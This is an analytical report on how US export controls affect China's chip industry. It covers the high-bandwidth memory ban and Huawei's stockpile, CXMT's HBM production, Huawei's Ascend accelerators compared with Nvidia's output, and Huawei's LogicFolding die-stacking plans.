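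Data from individual factories would be better evidence. Researchers could compare Chinese chipmakers that lost access to a foreign tool with similar ones that kept it, and track how soon each qualified a domestic replacement and how its yield changed. The chipmakers treat much of this information as secret.

### Early warnings and later restrictions

Allen suggests that the timing of the controls may explain the mixed evidence. Between 2018 and 2020, the United States cut off ZTE and Huawei and helped stop SMIC from getting an EUV machine. These actions frightened Chinese chipmakers and made them more willing to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which could still buy American components and expertise. The broad controls of 2022 and 2023 removed much of the toolmakers' foreign help but added less motivation, because Chinese companies and officials were already alarmed.

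YMTC's campaign fits this account well, because it began during the earlier period and in response to only a threat. The former Naura employee's claim fits less well, because if SMIC really did not give domestic toolmakers a proper chance until 2023, the later controls also created a good deal of new demand. The etching figures also suggest this. The controls very probably led Chinese chipmakers to adopt domestic tools for older chips sooner than they otherwise would have. It is much less certain whether Chinese toolmakers are now better at making advanced tools than they would have been with continued American help.

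The loss of foreign parts and service has visibly hurt Chinese chipmakers. SMIC lost production in 2025 because of problems maintaining and testing equipment, and some of its foreign tools reportedly stand idle for lack of spare parts. But shortages can also create work for Chinese suppliers. After the 2023 restrictions stopped the American toolmaker Lam Research from servicing some of its machines in China, Naura developed electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, to replace worn parts in those machines.

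The supply of parts may now limit Chinese toolmakers more than demand does. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that they have record orders extending into 2027, but that slow deliveries of parts could delay their sales. The worldwide AI boom may be as responsible for the slow deliveries as the controls are. Even so, because Chinese tools contain foreign parts, the United States and its allies could slow these companies by restricting those parts, even if Chinese chipmakers stop buying foreign machines.

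## High-bandwidth memory: the 2024 ban, the stockpile and domestic supply

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of AI accelerators. By the time companies had to comply, China had bought about 13 million stacks. Huawei has taken most of the two years since then to use up its share, so the ban began to hurt long after its official date. Chinese memory makers could weaken its effect within a few more years.

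### Why accelerators need HBM

A stack of HBM usually contains 8 or 12 DRAM dies. The memory maker etches holes through each die and fills them with copper so signals and power can pass through the stack. It grinds each die to a few hundredths of a millimeter thick and joins the dies with tiny bumps of solder. HBM sits closer to the processor than ordinary memory and has far more connections to it, so it delivers data much faster.

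Language models place very different demands on memory at different stages. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it has to read from memory both the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the stored results of its work on the text so far.

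Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how much memory speed matters. According to Epoch AI, the chip can on paper perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and its slower version reads 1.6 trillion bytes a second from memory. That is 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. When the chip processes a 1,000-token prompt, it has about 4,000 operations to perform for each byte it reads, more than enough to keep the processor busy. When it generates one token for one user, it has only about four, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

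Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the chip can read them 16 times a second, so it can generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user. At 4 terabytes a second, the limit is 40. Serving many users together helps, because each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, but the chip still has to read each user's stored text separately.

### A ban with a month's notice

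US officials and the press had signaled restrictions on HBM for many months before the rule appeared, according to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Chinese companies used the time to buy HBM, mainly from Samsung, which had won little business from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell.

BIS issued the rule on December 2, 2024. According to *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024), a guide by the law firm Covington, the rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of area. This includes HBM2E, the older type that made up most of the Chinese stockpile. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to the two largest suppliers, both South Korean.

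The rule took effect on December 2, but companies did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until December 31, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks in those four weeks. They put Samsung's total direct shipments at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million.

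### How long the stockpile lasted

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Patel and colleagues calculated that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of these chips, which is simply 13 million divided by eight. In practice other Chinese companies took some of the memory, and packaging ruined some more. The number of accelerators is better written as

N = S × h × y / k

where S is the number of stacks, h is the share that went to Huawei, y is the packaging yield and k is the number of stacks in each accelerator. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages worked. The stockpile would then support 13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 / 8, or about 1.04 million 910Cs.

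In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made roughly 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 of the older 910Bs, which need half as much memory. Together these chips used the same amount of memory as 760,000 910Cs. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that left Huawei with enough memory at the start of 2026 for another 280,000 910Cs.

This result depends heavily on the packaging yield. The table holds Huawei's share at 80%, assumes Huawei kept using memory at the same average rate, and counts "late 2024 and 2025" as 15 months.

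| Packaging yield | 910Cs the stockpile could support | Left at the start of 2026 | Stockpile runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 780,000 | 20,000 | January 2026 |
| 70% | 910,000 | 150,000 | End of March 2026 |
| 80% | 1,040,000 | 280,000 | Mid-June 2026 |
| 90% | 1,170,000 | 410,000 | Early September 2026 |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of that year. That would be about right if only 60% of packages worked. If 80% worked, the stockpile would have lasted until about June 2026. Smuggled memory would extend that to September 2026, based on Epoch AI's "highly speculative" estimate that it was enough for another 150,000 chips.

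By the same arithmetic, if Huawei received 80% of the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped during the four-week grace period, they were enough for about 560,000 910Cs, or 11 months of production at the average rate. Companies need some time to adjust to a new rule, and Samsung would have shipped some HBM that month anyway. But if the rule had taken full effect on the day it was announced, Huawei's stockpile could have run out in the summer of 2025.

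The ban may have reduced Huawei's output before the stockpile was empty. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough processor dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but would make only 805,000 because it lacked HBM. That shortage is hard to reconcile with a large amount of memory left over at the end of the year, unless Huawei was rationing its stockpile, which it had good reason to do if it could not replace the memory.

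Beijing evidently took the shortage seriously. In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to loosen the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. The ban had given Washington some bargaining leverage even while Chinese companies were still using stockpiled memory.

By the second half of 2026 the shortage was pushing up prices. Huawei raised the indicated price of its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM.

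A worldwide shortage of memory for AI has also contributed to these price rises. The Ascend 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose from about 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000 in September, a steeper rise than the 910C's. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence of the ban's effect. Reuters' sources said that HBM on China's gray market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, which a worldwide shortage alone would not explain.

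### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei designed its 2026 accelerator around the shortage. The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor dies but different memory.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Prefill | Decode and training |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Production | From early 2026 | From late 2026 |

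Huawei describes both types of memory as its own forms of HBM and has not disclosed who makes them. But Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was also producing plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM at the start of 2026.

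The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C. The lower bandwidth slows prefill only slightly, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT. Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, so the design makes some sense even for a company that can buy all the HBM it wants.

But a 950PR can't fully replace an accelerator with HBM. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale, or for training them with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text and learns from the results. Both require extensive decoding. Huawei's customers can do more prefill with a large supply of 950PRs, but they still need 950DTs to generate answers.

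Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much the company relies on each source of memory:

| Source of memory | Accelerators, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 (950PR) |
| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 (910C) |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 (950DT) |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 (950DT) |

Half of these accelerators do not use HBM, and only about one in six uses HBM made in China. Huawei will not have the stockpile in 2027, so to make as many accelerators with HBM as in 2026, it would have to triple its domestic supply of HBM or smuggle in much more.

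### CXMT's slow start

CXMT already makes ordinary memory on a large scale. It was founded in 2016 with money that came mostly from the city of Hefei, and in the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue. Its HBM business is tiny by comparison. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study, estimate how many of its wafers it devotes to HBM:

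| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | For HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is also working on HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's total HBM yield is about 25%, because only 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly. The dies are larger than those in ordinary memory and have to meet stricter requirements. Stacking them can crack or warp the thin silicon or leave faulty bonds. If each layer has the same chance of failing, a 70% yield for stacks of 8 implies about 59% for stacks of 12 (0.7^1.5), which would lower the total yield to about 20%.

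Suppose a wafer holds 500 memory dies. That would be enough for 62 stacks of eight with no defects, but at a 25% yield it makes about 16. The smaller version of the 950DT uses four stacks, so if 20% of stacks are lost in packaging, each wafer supports just over three accelerators. At that rate, 30,000 wafers a month would support more than 1.1 million accelerators a year.

CXMT will produce far less than this in 2026, because it is supposed to reach 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI calculates that these two delays cut the year's output by a factor of four. It also assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM, and so arrives at 240,000 accelerators, including XMC's contribution.

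News since September suggests that even 240,000 may be too high. According to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, by October 2025 and planned large-scale production for 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25, 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming the supplier, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is Chinese.

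CXMT is moving to HBM3E, the next generation. It was making small quantities by the end of August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October it was preparing for limited production within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Reuters, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

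One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4 in July and had sent customers samples of its successor. CXMT's HBM3E is therefore nominally one generation behind Samsung's HBM4, but about two generations behind in performance.

### How long the shortage may last

CXMT has a commercial reason not to hurry to expand HBM production. A wafer of its ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of its HBM and earns a higher margin. The memory boom lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) points out that these profits also give the company more money to expand into HBM. But Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers a month assumes that the government will push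 CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would.

Chinese companies began working on HBM before the ban. By spring 2024 CXMT had reportedly developed samples, and a group of companies led by Huawei aimed to expand domestic production by 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips*. Huawei and Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) denied reports that they were working together.

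Even so, the ban has very probably brought Chinese HBM production forward. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese accelerator makers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Without the ban, CXMT would therefore have little reason to start production while it has to scrap or rework most of what it makes.

The United States left CXMT fairly free to expand. The December 2024 package did not put CXMT on the Entity List, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues complained that it was still unlisted. Expecting a listing, CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. It could still buy advanced tools from Japan for making the copper connections through each die. The MATCH Act would close much of this gap because it names CXMT, but the company has had two years to prepare.

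Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028, when the weakness of Huawei's processors will start to matter more. If so, the ban will be at its strongest for only about two years, from when the stockpile runs out in mid-to-late 2026 until some time in 2028. CXMT's recent delays could make that period longer.

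## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's share of AI computing power

An AI accelerator needs both dense logic chips and fast memory, so China's output of accelerators is the best measure of the combined effect of the separate controls. Huawei makes most of them, and Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made accelerators. Huawei's output is rising fast, but Nvidia's is far larger and also growing, and the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's is not yet falling.

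### Which dies TSMC made

TSMC made the first Ascend chip, the 2019 Ascend 910, on a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the chip. The 2020 US rules were supposed to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei and leave it with SMIC. But Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after a teardown found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B.

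The two figures roughly agree. At $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², and at TSMC's defect density about 63% of them would work, giving about 2.5 million working dies. Huawei could have used some of the rest by switching off faulty cores.

Each 910B has one die and each 910C has two. If 80% of packages work, all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch AI counts from late 2024 through 2026 need about 2.98 million dies. TSMC's three million dies could therefore have supplied nearly all the logic in 910-series chips from late 2024 onward. They may not have, since Huawei had already used some of them in earlier chips and SMIC probably made some dies too. But McGuire suspects that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. The 950 series is a better test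 because it depends much more on SMIC.

The table lists Huawei's Ascend chips from the 910B to the planned 990. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with numbers of fewer bits, so makers list a speed for each number format. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. Huawei gave the specifications for the 960DT through the 980 in September 2026, as reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

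| Chip | Date | Logic dies | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2023 | TSMC and SMIC | | | 64 GB | |
| 910C | Late 2024 | Many from TSMC | | | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
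| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | Probably SMIC N+4 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |
| 990 | 2030 | Stacked dies | | | | |

Improvements in SMIC's manufacturing explain little of the planned speedup. The Ascend 970 would be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit calculations, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei has to achieve the remaining threefold gain mainly by putting more silicon into each package, which uses more of SMIC's wafers and gives each package more ways to fail.

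### The 950 compared with Nvidia's chips

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 8-bit PFLOPS | 1 | 2 | About 4.5 |
| 4-bit PFLOPS | 2 | None | 13.5 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022, though slightly more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice its bandwidth. The 950DT therefore looks much better suited to generating text, where bandwidth usually limits speed, than to training or processing long prompts.

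The 950 is also slower on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire noticed this in Huawei's 2025 roadmap and took it as a sign that SMIC could not make chips as good as those Huawei had obtained from TSMC. At least one finished product has also fallen short of the roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives 1.56 PFLOPS at 4 bits and up to 112 GB of memory for a card built on the 950PR, below the roadmap's 2 PFLOPS and 128 GB.

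Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. At the 950DT's more recent price of about $37,000, its bandwidth per dollar is little more than half the B300's. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300 directly, so many of them will pay the higher price for the 950DT.

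### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, assuming memory is the main limit on output. It converts these into H100-equivalents by dividing their 8-bit speed by the H100's. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip.

| | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
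| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

The 910C's value is implied by Epoch AI's total. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average less than a sixth of the computing power, so the total computing power of Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be 6%.

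Nearly two fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from 910Cs, which use foreign memory and largely TSMC dies. Without those chips and the 950DTs that use smuggled memory, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's.

The count depends on several uncertain inputs, but most of them would have to be very wrong to change the result much. If Huawei made none of the 240,000 accelerators expected to use Chinese HBM, its share would fall only from 3.8% to 3.3%. The total of 1.5 million also agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expected Ascend shipments.

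Treating memory as the limit looks reasonable. The 1.07 million 950-series accelerators need about 2.7 million dies, allowing for packages that fail. If each wafer yields 50 working dies, as in the earlier example, SMIC would need to make about 4,500 wafers a month, far less than most estimates of its advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues likewise thought that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer would be enough for a very large output of Ascend dies. But Huawei's phones and other Chinese chip designers also need SMIC's advanced wafers.

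### With only Chinese memory

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make using only HBM from Chinese suppliers. Without the 950PR, that comes to about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's output would grow from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%.

The model breaks the gap into two parts:

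Nvidia's output / Huawei's output = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM)

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | About 200 | About 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Nvidia's new chips will do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which will offset much of Huawei's gain from a better HBM supply. Huawei could also pair more logic with its memory, but the supply of wafers from SMIC might then limit its production.

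Huawei's share of total bandwidth rises from 1.4% to 3.2%, which is still very small but more than twice what its share of arithmetic would be in 2028. Bandwidth is probably the better measure for a company that wants to serve a finished model to many users.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that neither packaging nor logic dies run short before memory does. If either did, Huawei's output would be lower than estimated. The largest uncertainty for 2028 may be the design of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip that year. Epoch AI gives each one 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. In the model, Nvidia has a fixed supply of memory, so doubling the amount in each chip would roughly halve its output and cut its lead over Huawei from about 100 times to 50. Even at the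 extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, the gap is more than 20 to 1.

Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to change this. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion and Huawei's output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also worked out a deliberately optimistic case for 2030. In that case, China's memory makers produce 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The comparison favors Huawei because Nvidia's output will very likely grow between 2028 and 2030.

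The 2030 case is a rough calculation, and Huawei has since published figures that change it. Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS at 4 bits, which implies 8 PFLOPS at 8 bits if the chip runs half as fast in that format, as the 950 does. Huawei now promises 28 PFLOPS at 4 bits but only 7.2 at 8 bits. The same number of chips would therefore deliver 75% more than Epoch AI's figure at 4 bits and 10% less than the implied figure at 8 bits.

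### The CFR projection

McGuire used a different method nine months earlier. He started with published estimates of Huawei's chip production, assumed production would grow quickly, and multiplied by the performance figures in the two companies' roadmaps. His high case doubles the number of Huawei chips in his middle case.

| | McGuire, middle case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
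| Ascends made in 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips made in 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output, 2026 | About 2% | 4% | 3.8% |
| The same, 2027 | 1% | 2% | About 1%, with Chinese HBM only |

The two analyses use inputs that differ by as much as a factor of two, but both put Huawei's share in the low single digits. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's share falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027 even though the number of Ascend chips grows fivefold, because Nvidia more than doubles its own chip count and each of its chips becomes much faster. He calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

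The two analyses are not fully independent, because both take their performance figures from the same two companies. McGuire was also arguing for keeping the controls, though he chose inputs that favored Huawei for his high case. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 matches that case rather than his middle one.

Huawei's output is growing, but as a share of Nvidia's it is at best holding steady. The number of Ascend chips nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Their total computing power rose by at least 40%, less than the number of chips did, because the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C. That is rapid growth for a company under sanctions, and it matters a lot to Chinese buyers who can get little else.

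### Huawei brings the 960 forward

On September 17, 2026, after Epoch AI had built its model, Huawei said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* for the state-run Global Times, and Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, both reported the change. A week later, Somala and Bye (2026) noted the new roadmap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's report, but still put Huawei's 2026 output at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

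Launching the 960DT earlier does not by itself raise the total computing power Huawei can produce. The chip has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT and twice the memory, so a given amount of HBM provides the same computing power in either chip. Compared with the smaller 96 GB version of the 950DT, the 960DT provides a third less computing power per gigabyte. The 960DT also needs 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so if Huawei ships it in volume in early 2027, either its memory suppliers will have improved faster than CXMT's recent trouble suggests or Huawei will have found more foreign memory.

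The companion chip, the 960PR, may matter more. It has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei again plans to use slower memory that China can make in large amounts. Epoch AI had seen no sign of this in the earlier roadmap. If Huawei made a million 960PRs in 2028, for example, they would add about a million H100-equivalents, as much as all of its Chinese-made HBM is expected to support that year. Huawei's output of computing power would then be about 2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

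The 960PR's promised 4-bit speed is also double what Huawei had led people to expect, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The chip is due in the third quarter of 2027, and its 8 PFLOPS would match the speed Epoch AI had expected from the 970 in late 2028. Nvidia's B200 reached about that speed in late 2024, so the lag on this measure would shrink from four years to less than three. At 8 bits, however, the 960PR would only equal the H100, five years after Nvidia began shipping it.

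Huawei still cannot make enough chips. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted this at the same event and that some of its new figures still lack a datasheet. A few days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad.

### Linking more chips

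Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips in a network where they can all send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Outside the rack, each chip sends data at a ninth of that speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, joins 8,192. The SuperPoD takes up 128 racks and 1,000 square meters, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. On paper, it does as much 4-bit arithmetic as 17 Nvidia racks of B300 chips.

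The 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD are not all equally well connected. Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Each chip can send about 1 TB of data a second into the network, slightly more than Nvidia's 0.9 TB within a rack. But data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, which may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much data distant chips can exchange per second.

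The design suits some models better than others, and Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive at running mixture-of-experts models. Many large models are of this type, containing many small networks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so that each chip has less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are short. Huawei's large systems could run such models well if its software keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips.

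Linking chips helps Huawei use them efficiently but doesn't increase its supply. Huawei could build about 130 SuperPoDs if it used every Ascend 950 chip made in 2026. In McGuire's high case, it makes enough chips for about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

### Software and DeepSeek

H100-equivalents measure what a chip could do, and software determines how much of that its users get. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which the world's leading AI companies have helped correct for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. According to McGuire, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although on paper it should reach 79%. In tests that Epoch AI cites, switching the program used to run models let the same Nvidia rack generate almost five times as many tokens.

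In September 2025 Huawei promised to make CANN open source by the end of the year. It has since released many components, so outside developers can now find and fix faults in them. The 950 also has circuits that run programs written in Nvidia's style, which take up some of the chip's area. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* credits a new version of CANN with making the chip more attractive, and mentions reports that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

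DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's Ascend chips have improved but remain weak for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. By June 2026 its V4 model was running on the Ascend 950 platform, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. These chips are for running models, and The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

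The controls have probably sped up CANN's improvement by giving customers a reason to work through its faults, just as they helped Chinese toolmakers. Hardware limits cannot stop software from improving, and better software could narrow the gap in actual performance even if the gap in chip specifications stays the same.

The Chinese chip designers Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production, and MetaX has been mass-producing its C600, made with an entirely domestic process, since May, according to Ma. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese-made computing power, Chinese companies including Huawei make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output. A full comparison would also count Google's and AMD's chips on the American side. The other Chinese companies need the same scarce memory and SMIC wafers as Huawei, so some of their growth will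 use supplies that Huawei would otherwise have used.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which splits a processor between two dies and stacks them face to face. The solder bumps used in HBM are too large and too far apart for this, so the manufacturer uses hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads directly together. A signal that would have crossed the die along a wire can instead take a short path to the other die.

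Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but only one layer's area. By that measure, the density of its phone chips rises from 155 million transistors per square millimeter in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, with the first partly folded chip. Huawei plans to reach 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, and compares the 2031 figure to a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers could reach at most about 310 million, so the 2031 target would require further improvements, such as a third layer or a denser layout.

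A chip with that density still wouldn't match one from a real 1.4 nm process, because its transistors would be 5 nm or 7 nm-class and use more power. The heat from several layers would also have to escape through the area of one. Huawei would need two or more wafers for the transistors that a 1.4 nm process fits on one, so the same SMIC factory would make half as many chips or fewer.

Stacking also lowers yield. If 70% of phone dies work and Huawei bonds them in pairs without testing them first, both dies will work in 49% of stacks. For an 800 mm² AI die with a yield of 12%, about 1.4% of stacks would work. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, but the bonding can also fail.

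Huawei says its 2026 phone chip uses 41% less power than the last one and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the chip can't do both at once. The power figure comes from running the chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts instead of 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so those settings alone would save about 39% (1 − 2.5/2.75 × (0.9/1.1)²). Stacking helps mainly because shorter wires let the chip do the same work at the lower settings.

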